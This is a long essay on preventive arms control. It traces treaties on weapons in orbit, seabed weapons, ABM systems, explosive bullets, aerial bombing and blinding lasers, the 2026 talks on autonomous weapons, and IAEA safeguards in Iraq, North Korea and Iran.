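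In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia had launched two years earlier, had already aroused suspicion. Russia said it was testing how equipment withstands radiation, but the American government did not believe this. SWP, a German foreign policy institute, reports a consensus that the satellite is not itself a live weapon (SWP, 2025).

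In the latest reports, published on 23 November 2026, three German news organisations said that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a different satellite, Sputnik-S, with a nuclear explosive on board, before the end of the year. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, traces these reports to warnings from early November that the satellite had been sitting fully built near Moscow for several years and could go into space within 60 days. The German wording varies between Russia "could" launch it and "apparently plans" to, so Lewis cannot tell how confident the original analysts were.

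The German government would not confirm the reports but said it took them very seriously (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). The Kremlin dismissed them (The Moscow Times, 2026, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*), and the Russian embassy in Berlin said that Russia strictly observes the treaty (Semana, *¿Rusia está por lanzar un satélite con una bomba atómica?*).

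If the reports are right, Russia has not yet broken the Outer Space Treaty, because a satellite in storage is legal. Launching it with a bomb inside would be a violation, unless Russia had first withdrawn, which takes a year's notice. Other governments would see the launch but would need secret intelligence to show what the satellite carried.

### The ocean floor

In the late 1960s, an arms race on the ocean floor seemed possible. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*, the minutes of a secret meeting of senior American officials in May 1968, lists systems the Pentagon was considering. They included a vehicle that would crawl along the bottom, a submersible whose middle section would stay in place, and tunnels for missiles in capsules. None was in the Pentagon's five-year development programme, and the president's science adviser, Donald Hornig, did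 not find the deep ocean attractive for such weapons at the time.

Paul Nitze, the deputy secretary of defence, thought the United States should hesitate to give up the option because it had better access to the sea than the Soviet Union, which had more land for missiles. William Foster, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, replied that "non-armament" was usually much easier to achieve than disarmament.

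The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out their objections in April 1969, in a paper attached to Ware (1969), *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. They argued that too little was known about the oceans to foresee all the disadvantages of a ban. They objected whether or not the United States was already developing a seabed weapon, because it might need one in the future. In the Collingridge dilemma, ignorance is usually a problem for those who want to regulate, but the Joint Chiefs used it as a reason to oppose regulation.

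Other officials drew the opposite conclusion. *Telegram 75159 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (Office of the Historian, 1969), which gave American diplomats their instructions, warned that agreement might be impossible once deployments had started. The American draft treaty dealt with the uncertainty by providing for a later conference to consider how technology had changed. Gerard Smith, Foster's successor, also had a practical reason. In *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1969), he told Henry Kissinger that the seabed was the only subject at the Geneva disarmament talks that seemed negotiable.

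*Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the two countries' drafts. NTI's *Seabed Treaty Text* (1971) gives the final wording.

| | Soviet draft, March 1969 | American draft, May 1969 | Treaty, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it bans | All military uses of the seabed | Fixed nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and structures designed for them |
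| Where | Beyond 12 miles from the coast | Beyond 3 miles | Beyond 12 miles |
| How states check | All installations open to inspection, if both sides allow it | Observation with existing means | Observation, then consultation and, if states agree, inspection |

The Soviet Union gave up its demand for complete demilitarisation of the seabed, which would have outlawed the listening devices that the United States used to track submarines. The United States gave up the option of placing fixed missiles on the deep seabed and accepted the wider coastal zone. Both kept their missile submarines, which already carried a large share of their nuclear forces. A coastal state could still put weapons on the seabed within 12 miles of its own coast.

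Richard Helms, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, expected American intelligence to detect a large deployment of nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, but not necessarily one or two weapons. American negotiators accepted that because nobody would gain much by breaking the treaty for so few. The Pentagon usually insisted on inspection but opposed it this time, because the United States had more installations on the ocean floor than any other country and would have had the most to reveal. The treaty took effect in 1972, and review conferences in 1977, 1983 and 1989 all judged it effective.

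### Missile defences "based on other physical principles"

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each superpower two sites for defences against long-range missiles, later reduced to one. According to NTI's summary, Article V also prohibited developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The defences of the time used radars to guide interceptor missiles, but the negotiators knew that lasers or particle beams might one day be used instead.

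They dealt with this possibility in Agreed Statement D, which covers any future system "based on other physical principles" with parts that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. If one appeared, the two governments would discuss specific limits and add them to the treaty by agreement. The statement appears with the treaty's other side agreements in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

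In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defences that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said that the ABM Treaty permitted development and testing of systems based on new principles. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, had worked out the legal case for this "broad" reading. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* printed the disputed provisions.

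Much of the argument was about the word "currently" in Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Supporters of the narrow reading took the word to mean that the list only described the technology of 1972, so the treaty also covered whatever replaced it. Supporters of the broad reading treated the list as the definition, which left Agreed Statement D as the only rule for newer devices.

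| New kinds of missile defence | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and testing them in space | Banned by Article V | Allowed |
| Developing and testing them at fixed sites on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deploying them | Banned unless the parties change the treaty | Banned until the parties agree on limits |

Sofaer's side asked why the negotiators would have written Agreed Statement D if the treaty already covered future inventions. According to its opening words, the statement was meant to ensure that the parties kept their existing obligation not to deploy defences beyond those the treaty allowed. That makes little sense if the obligation applied only to the technology of 1972. The narrow reading therefore seems the better one, and Smith, who had led the American negotiators, defended it. Sofaer also relied on secret records of the talks, which he thought showed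 that the Soviet Union had never accepted a ban on testing unknown devices.

Reagan's government said the broad reading was justified but that its programme would follow the narrow one. Congress refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and President Bill Clinton's government formally returned to that reading in 1993. The United States left the treaty in 2002, before either country had deployed a laser that could stop long-range missiles.

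The negotiators had foreseen the right kind of technology thirteen years before the dispute, but they could describe it only as something different from what they had. Once one government wanted to test such a device, it had a reason to look for a reading of the treaty that allowed the test. Agreed Statement E banned something more specific, an interceptor carrying several independently guided warheads. The American delegation also tried to define missile defence by events that others could observe. It declared that it would treat a missile as a tested interceptor if, for example, the missile flew against a target that followed the path of a long-range ballistic missile.

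Later negotiators combined both methods. In 1997, the American and Russian presidents agreed on how to separate permitted defences against shorter-range missiles from restricted defences (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). Test targets for the faster permitted systems could fly no faster than 5 kilometres a second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. The presidents relied on the phrase "other physical principles" to cover devices in space that nobody had built.

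### Banning weapons nobody could name

In 1975 the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to support a much broader treaty, which would ban the development and manufacture of any new type of weapon of mass destruction and leave the types to later negotiation. Western governments objected that nobody could define or verify a ban on an unidentified weapon. An inspector in a physics laboratory would not know what to look for, and a government could not tell which research it had promised to stop. Western governments preferred to negotiate a separate treaty for each new weapon once it had been identified.

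In 1977 the Soviet Union gave examples of the weapons its proposed ban would cover, including radiological weapons and devices that would harm living things with particle beams, very low-pitched sound or electromagnetic radiation. This made the proposal less vague but did not win over the Western governments. Anyone trying to define superintelligence in law has a similar choice between a list, which covers only what its drafters can imagine, and a general ban, which leaves the parties to argue about whether it covers each new device.

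Negotiators can also fail to agree on definitions when the weapon already exists. Ford (2021), in *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021*, describes talks in 1926 and 1927 in which governments could not agree how to measure air power. Some wanted to count engine horsepower, others the weight aircraft could carry or the number of people in the air service, and each preferred the measure that suited its own air force. Ford, a former senior American arms control official, regards Russian proposals to ban weapons in space as traps for countries that obey the law. The Soviet proposal of 1975 raised similar suspicions because nobody could have checked whether countries were complying, so the ban would have restricted only those that chose to obey it.

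Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, were the one item on the Soviet list that both superpowers could define. The United States had tested some around 1950 and lost interest. In July 1979 the two governments gave the disarmament conference in Geneva a joint draft of the main elements of a treaty. The treaty would have banned devices specifically designed to cause harm by spreading radioactive material, but not nuclear explosives.

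The draft defined the weapon clearly and had the support of both superpowers, but it never became a treaty. Sweden and others thought that bombing a nuclear power station was a more realistic way to spread radiation, and wanted to ban such attacks too. Some governments feared that excluding nuclear explosives from the ban would make nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Others saw little point in spending years negotiating over a weapon that no army had adopted. Neither superpower cared enough about the ban to make the concessions that might have saved it.

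### Whether states ban only what they do not want

A sceptic would say that states ban weapons in advance only when they do not want them. The United States had no plans for bombs in orbit and no funded programme for seabed missiles, but it refused to give up its listening devices or missile submarines. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) partly supports this view. It reviews attempts to limit weapons from antiquity onwards and concludes that military value matters most in whether states want a limit. Most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective, but the paper cautions that it is too simple to conclude that no useful weapon can be banned.

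The failure of the radiological draft shows that a lack of demand for a weapon is not enough to produce a ban. Diplomats put little effort into banning weapons that nobody wants, and disputes about other issues can easily hold up such a treaty.

The seabed case also shows that a government can be divided about what it wants. The Joint Chiefs thought giving up seabed weapons could do grave harm, and President Richard Nixon overruled them. Overruling them would probably have been harder if the navy had already been operating such weapons and companies had been building them. At the 1968 meeting, Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, gave another reason for early agreement. He thought seabed missiles would be expensive and make neither country safer. Each country might still have built them for fear that the other would, and a ban could remove that fear at little expense.

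Demand for a weapon can also change after a treaty bans it. Orbiting bombs had little appeal in 1967, when missiles on the ground were easier to control and maintain. A bomb in orbit that can destroy satellites is more useful now that armies depend on them. If Russia puts one into orbit, the sceptic could argue that the ban lasted almost sixty years only because nobody had a strong reason to break it. If Russia holds back, the treaty may be part of the reason, but so may the risk that such an attack would destroy Russia's own satellites.

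In *The Case for Preventive Arms Control*, Kumst proposes a way to act early without a blanket ban. Boards of scientists would watch civilian and military research, identify possible weapons and assess their dangers before armed forces wanted them. Governments could then prohibit a particular device, as they did with blinding lasers. This would avoid the main Western objection of 1975, but it would work only if states let the boards see secret research. The boards would also sometimes be wrong about which weapons were coming.

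The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has warned that rules for technologies that never arrive become legal debris. A treaty against low-pitched sound weapons, for example, might still be in force today with nothing to regulate. Such a rule takes up diplomats' time, and someone may later try to stretch its wording to cover an invention its drafters never considered. But it can be hard to tell debris from success. The deep seabed would be free of missiles whether the treaty had kept them away or nobody had ever wanted to put them there. In 2000 the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit might have looked like debris, but it is now the main legal obstacle to launching a satellite like Sputnik-S.

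## Explosive bullets, aerial bombing and blinding lasers: bans before battlefield use

Governments have rarely tried to ban a battlefield weapon before armies used it. The best-documented attempts are the bans on explosive bullets in 1868, aerial bombing in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995. Enough time has passed to see what happened after each ban, though none of these weapons threatened civilisation.

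The line between early and late rules is blurry. In a research project he presented at the University of Oxford, Neil Renic, a specialist in the regulation of armed conflict, distinguishes three periods: before a weapon has appeared in battle, while its use is new and limited, and after long and widespread use. Explosive bullets already existed in 1868, as did prototypes of blinding lasers in 1995, but the rules against them were early because no army had yet come to depend on either weapon.

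Anyone negotiating over a new weapon must weigh how useful armed forces expect it to be against how strongly people object to it on moral grounds. Before the weapon has been used, both depend on prediction. In 1899, when a peace conference at The Hague discussed banning shells filled with poison gas, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody had yet developed such shells, so nobody could prove that they were inhumane. A government that expects to gain from a weapon will resist a ban, but one that expects its rivals to gain more has a selfish reason to support the ban.

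### Explosive bullets and the bullets that followed

The first explosive bullets were meant for ammunition wagons and exploded when they hit something hard. By 1867 newer versions also exploded in softer targets, including human bodies, where the gases and fragments caused terrible wounds. The Russian government offered to give them up if other states did, and called a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. Nineteen states signed a declaration renouncing explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. Its preamble stated the broader principle that weapons should not cause suffering beyond what war requires.

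States agreed to ban explosive bullets even though the bullets had some military value. Russia may have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting them. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for a small army, obtained a clause that limited the ban to wars between the signatories. That left British forces free to fire explosive bullets in colonial wars.

In the 1890s British soldiers complained that their new rifle made small, clean wounds that seldom stopped an attacker. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded on impact and tore a much larger hole. Members of Parliament asked in 1898 whether this broke the St Petersburg Declaration. The government replied, correctly, that the dum-dum did not explode, but it had more trouble answering the charge that the bullet violated the spirit of the declaration.

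At The Hague in 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, opposed a ban on expanding bullets, arguing that "civilised" soldiers stopped fighting when wounded but "savages" kept coming. Other governments adopted the ban anyway, partly because they thought it would mainly hurt Britain. They took much of their reasoning from the 1868 declaration. Britain accepted the ban in 1907, when the damage to its reputation outweighed the benefit of the bullets, although some officers still wanted them.

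The ban covered only explosive bullets, and its drafters had not foreseen the dum-dum, but critics of that bullet could cite the principle in the preamble. The history of chemical weapons also suggests that general wording can remain useful as weapons change. Governments applied the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has about 350 words, to new chemical weapons for decades without amending it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more than 200 pages long, yet states could add the novichok nerve agents to its lists only through a formal amendment, which required the consent of the country that had invented them. General wording can also invite evasion, as the dispute over the ABM Treaty showed. It probably works best when the new weapon harms its victims in much the same way as the old one.

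The Hoover Institution, an American research centre, describes the record of regulating expanding bullets and chemical weapons as mixed.

### The five-year ban on bombing from balloons

The delegates at The Hague in 1899 also agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons for five years. Balloons drifted with the wind, so their crews could not aim well enough to spare civilians. The delegates limited the ban to five years because they expected steerable, more accurate airships soon.

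When governments met again in 1907, inventors had built better airships and the first aeroplanes, and several countries had changed sides. France, Germany and Italy had ratified the 1899 ban but now opposed a general renewal, since each thought its progress in aviation would give it an advantage. Britain had refused to ratify in 1899, when Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, wanted to explore dropping bombs from balloons. By 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported an extension. The moral objection to bombing had hardly changed since 1899, so how useful each government expected bombing to be explains the shift much better.

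The expiry date also mattered. It was a sensible response to ignorance about the technology, but it meant that governments had to renew the ban just as they were becoming interested in the weapon, or it would lapse. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 also provided for regular reviews, but it stayed in force unless its members changed it.

The 1907 conference added a lasting rule to the law of land warfare forbidding attacks on undefended towns "by whatever means", including from the air. In November 1911 an Italian airman dropped bombs in Libya during a war with the Ottoman Empire. By the end of the First World War all the major powers had bombed enemy cities.

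Two more attempts failed between the wars. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules against bombing civilians to terrorise them, but no government adopted the rules. In 1932 the United States proposed abolishing all bombers. Some governments replied that a ban would offer little protection because a state could turn civil aircraft into bombers. Efforts to limit the military use of AI face the same difficulty because militaries and businesses can use the same software.

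### How campaigners made up for the lack of victims

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons. A laser can also burn the retina, and by the 1980s several countries were working on lasers that could blind enemy soldiers. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, and it tried again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that a few states with an interest in the weapon objected, while most thought such a weapon was science fiction. Doswald-Beck wrote as an insider, having been a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led much of the later campaign.

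Officials who took blinding lasers seriously often argued that it was better to be blind than dead. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991 to examine how lasers damage the eye and how blindness compares with other war injuries. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) countered the argument more directly, saying that armies were developing these lasers to make killing easier and that enemies would probably shoot a soldier they had just blinded.

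Most campaigns against a weapon draw on outrage at what it has done, as the campaign for control of the atomic bomb did after Hiroshima. Campaigners against a weapon that nobody has used must "construct" that outrage, usually by comparing the weapon with something people already condemn. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918... Lasers 1990s?*, and its cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Other opponents of laser weapons pointed out that many countries still executed criminals but none punished them by blinding.

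The comparison with gas was effective because the injury was the same, even though the weapons had little else in common. Analogies can mislead by making people feel they know what a new weapon will do, but here the campaigners had medical evidence to support the comparison.

The lasers may have had some victims. Human Rights Watch quotes an American military intelligence centre's view that laser eye injuries had very probably occurred in the Iran-Iraq War. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, reports the ICRC's account of an American soldier who lost the sight in one eye during the 1991 Gulf War after seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker. But these cases were few and little known, so they did not create the kind of opposition to lasers that casualties in the trenches had created to gas.

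### The two lasers of 1995

In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, displayed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among its main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser of its own. The army said the laser was for finding and disabling optical equipment, but it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) away. Doswald-Beck thinks the two devices helped the campaign by ending the indifference of officials who had believed such weapons would come much later, if ever.

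The lasers seem to have mattered less to most governments than to the United States. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, before Norinco's display, 25 countries had already supported a ban. Only the American delegation opposed any ban. But one opponent could block it, because the conference was likely to work by consensus.

Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defence, William Perry, in July. On 31 August the army signed a contract for 50 of the rifle-mounted lasers. The next day Perry announced that the Department of Defense prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support negotiations on a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had chosen his words to protect the army's laser, since the policy covered only "unenhanced vision". It would not have protected a soldier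 looking through binoculars, even though the lenses would concentrate the beam on the eye. But in October the Pentagon cancelled the army's programme, and Norinco also appears to have withdrawn its device.

On 13 October 1995 states adopted the ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that lets members add rules on particular weapons. Article 1 forbids the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of their functions. The article follows the American wording on unenhanced vision. Another article exempts blindness caused incidentally by other military lasers. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it. By July 2024, 110 states had joined the protocol, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian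 Law.

The ICRC's 2019 essay on timing, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concludes from this case that a ban is most likely to succeed when a usable weapon seems imminent but has not reached the battlefield. Before that, governments dismiss the danger, and once the weapon is in use, their armies rely on it. This usefully refines the Collingridge dilemma by suggesting that some of the missing knowledge arrives before the weapon becomes entrenched. But the conclusion relies heavily on one case, and a government can just as easily decide to keep a weapon because it is imminent. The first American flight tests of multiple warheads also made the danger concrete, but the White House went ahead.

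Blinding lasers were also easy to give up. The United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield laser weapons by some estimates, but had not brought any fully into service. Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in these programmes that the weapons would add little to an army that already had accurate missiles and shells. SIPRI also describes their military value as limited, though it considers the protocol an important achievement. Strong moral objections and low expected usefulness both favoured the ban, so the case does not show whether the objections alone would have been enough to stop a weapon that generals badly wanted.

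### Whether failed rules help later ones

Some defenders of early regulation argue that critics judge it too soon. They say even a failed ban may have lasting value because it establishes that the weapon should be regulated by law, gives later negotiators wording to build on and makes governments explain themselves when they ignore it.

Expanding bullets fit this argument well, and poison gas fits it to a lesser degree. The 1899 ban on gas shells did not prevent gas attacks in the First World War, but governments renewed the ban in 1925 and strengthened it in 1993.

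Aerial bombing is the hardest case. In 1915 French officials justified an early raid on German factories by saying the factories made poison gas, which suggests they felt a need to excuse the raid. In the 1930s the League of Nations cited the unadopted rules of 1923 when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities. At the start of the Second World War several governments promised to spare civilians. In 1963 a court in Tokyo treated the 1923 rules as binding custom when it considered the legality of the atomic bombings.

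This is good evidence that the rules influenced what governments and judges said, but much weaker evidence that they influenced what air forces did. German bombers attacked Warsaw, Rotterdam and London, and British and American bombers burned Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo. States banned bombing from balloons in 1899 but did not agree on detailed rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977. The 1923 rules may have helped the 1977 negotiators, but so did the memory of ruined cities, and the two influences are hard to separate. If a catastrophe has to come between the failed rule and the successful one, the argument offers little comfort about weapons that could kill a large share of humanity.

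The argument is also hard to disprove, because supporters can count a successful early ban as evidence for it and say that the value of a failed one will appear later. A fairer test would compare weapons that had early rules with weapons that had none. Armies laid landmines for decades before most states banned anti-personnel mines in the Ottawa Convention of 1997, so strong rules can appear without an early attempt. Strong rules can also weaken. According to the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation*, several European states announced or pursued plans to leave the convention in 2025, when they again saw mines as useful for their defence.

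Three cases are too few to show how often early bans succeed, especially since they have little in common except timing. They do suggest that a failed or partial rule is most likely to help when a later weapon resembles the one it covered and armies do not depend on it, as with expanding bullets, which resembled explosive ones. The early rules hardly restrained bombing, which became central to how great powers fought.

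### Autonomous weapons and the conference of November 2026

Governments are now negotiating over autonomous weapons under the same convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. Once a person activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. Not every autonomous weapon uses AI, and many military drones are not autonomous, because a human operator still chooses their targets.

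The members of the convention agreed in 2013 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts followed, and on 4 September 2026 it agreed by consensus on elements for a possible agreement. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair told delegates that these include a description of the weapons, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility. Austria complained that a few delegations had removed important paragraphs at the last minute, but still wanted to use the text as a basis for negotiating a treaty.

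Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions and that existing law was enough. It also argued that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce harm to civilians. Russia may be right about a system that aims more accurately than a frightened soldier, but wrong about one that cannot recognise a soldier trying to surrender. As with gas shells in 1899, each side can say that the other has not proved its case.

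The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of its 128 members can block a decision. The conference therefore gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and left open whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

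It may already be too late to act on autonomous weapons before they are used in battle. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as already a reality. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that experts knew of no confirmed case in which a fully autonomous weapon had directly targeted people. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have appeared in a few conflicts, though WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* notes that they have not been widely deployed. Autonomous weapons therefore seem to be in new but limited use, when the time for early regulation is running out.

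Blinding lasers are an imperfect precedent for banning autonomous weapons. The lasers caused one distinctive injury, whereas an autonomous drone kills with the same explosives as a drone that a person steers. The objection to autonomous weapons concerns who or what made the decision, which is harder to illustrate in a campaign than an injury. Autonomy is also harder to define, because it is a matter of degree and engineers can add it to many existing weapons with software.

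Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons differ even more in how useful governments expect them to be. In 1995 the United States was the only government openly opposed to a ban on blinding lasers, and it gave up a weapon of doubtful value. By contrast, the United States promises dominance in autonomous weapons in its 2025 national security strategy, as CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* finds few states ready to prohibit capabilities they increasingly see as the future of war.

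Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) propose that willing states leave the consensus process and write their own treaty by majority vote, as others did with the Oslo ban on cluster munitions. The researchers accept that the treaty would not immediately bind the largest military powers, but expect its standards to spread. The ban on expanding bullets is some evidence for this, since Britain rejected it in 1899 and accepted it eight years later. But the United States and Russia would be giving up weapons they are starting to plan their forces around, which is a bigger concession than Britain made in giving up one kind of bullet.

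## Limiting nuclear arsenals that already exist

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five states had tested nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union had almost 40,000 warheads between them. Armed forces had trained to use the weapons, alliances depended on them and large industries made them. Governments have since tried to keep other states from building the bomb and to limit the two largest arsenals. Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than most experts expected, and the number of warheads has fallen by more than 80% from its peak. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces ended in February 2026, and only South Africa has given up nuclear weapons it built itself.

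### The bargain of 1968

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret Pentagon study he had just received listed eight likely candidates, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. Carl Robichaud, who helps run a grant programme on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that this prospect alarmed both the United States and the Soviet Union, and that they worked together on a treaty in the middle of the Cold War.

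Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, they may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the nuclear powers promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

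India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and France and China joined only in 1992. Any member may leave with three months' notice. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. It became harder to get around after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed to sell a list of goods only to buyers that accepted inspections.

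### How inspectors account for fissile material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Its inspectors mostly keep accounts of fissile material. Their basic unit is the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, but the IAEA's figures allow for losses in manufacturing.

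The accounts resemble those of a warehouse:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109 kg, the missing kilogram is an eighth of a significant quantity, and it may be stuck in the pipes. Large plants are much harder to check. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms, so they do not rely on measurement alone.

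Inspectors also check containers at random. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2.5 kg of uranium-235 in each. To steal one significant quantity, a government would have to empty ten containers and refill them with something else. Inspectors who test 14 containers have a 52% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and testing 41 raises the chance to about 90%. The glossary lists borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection as one way a government might conceal the theft.

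Inspectors need to return more often when a state could turn its material into bomb parts more quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else, and estimates that making the parts would take 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months from material in used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, as it reminded Iran (IAEA, 2025). By these estimates, a well-prepared state that already had the metal could make the parts before inspectors noticed the loss.

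Critics also think the quantities are too large. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that if the IAEA did the same it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already too small. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to divide the figures by about eight, which would lower plutonium's to 1 kg. Without more money, the agency would miss its goals more often after such a change.

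In 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other on-site checks, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations teams discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings close to those the inspectors had visited. Under the standard agreement, a state declares its own materials and facilities. The inspectors had been checking whether Iraq's list was accurate, but they had little power to find out whether it was complete. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash project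 to make one bomb from the highly enriched uranium that the inspectors were monitoring, but the war stopped the project.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 states have accepted it. According to a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, the IAEA has reached the "broader conclusion" for 75 states, meaning that all of their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It is still evaluating 63 others that have accepted the protocol.

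Inspectors detected North Korea's violation in 1992, when they analysed samples and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites and threatened to leave the treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor for eight years, but the deal collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had known about the violation for more than a decade, but none would accept the casualties that stopping it by force would probably cause, since North Korean artillery could reach Seoul.

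### Iran and the review conference of 2026

The IAEA concluded that Iran, which is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67%, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons.

International inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day until Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) reports that it withdrew all its inspectors by the end of that month for their safety. Iran has since kept them out of its enrichment sites, and a second war began in February 2026. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take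 ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, states that inspectors still cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. The material is enriched to 60%, so it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to check such material every month but has not checked this stockpile for well over a year. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency cannot rule out diversion, and that Iran accuses its attackers of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for the strikes.

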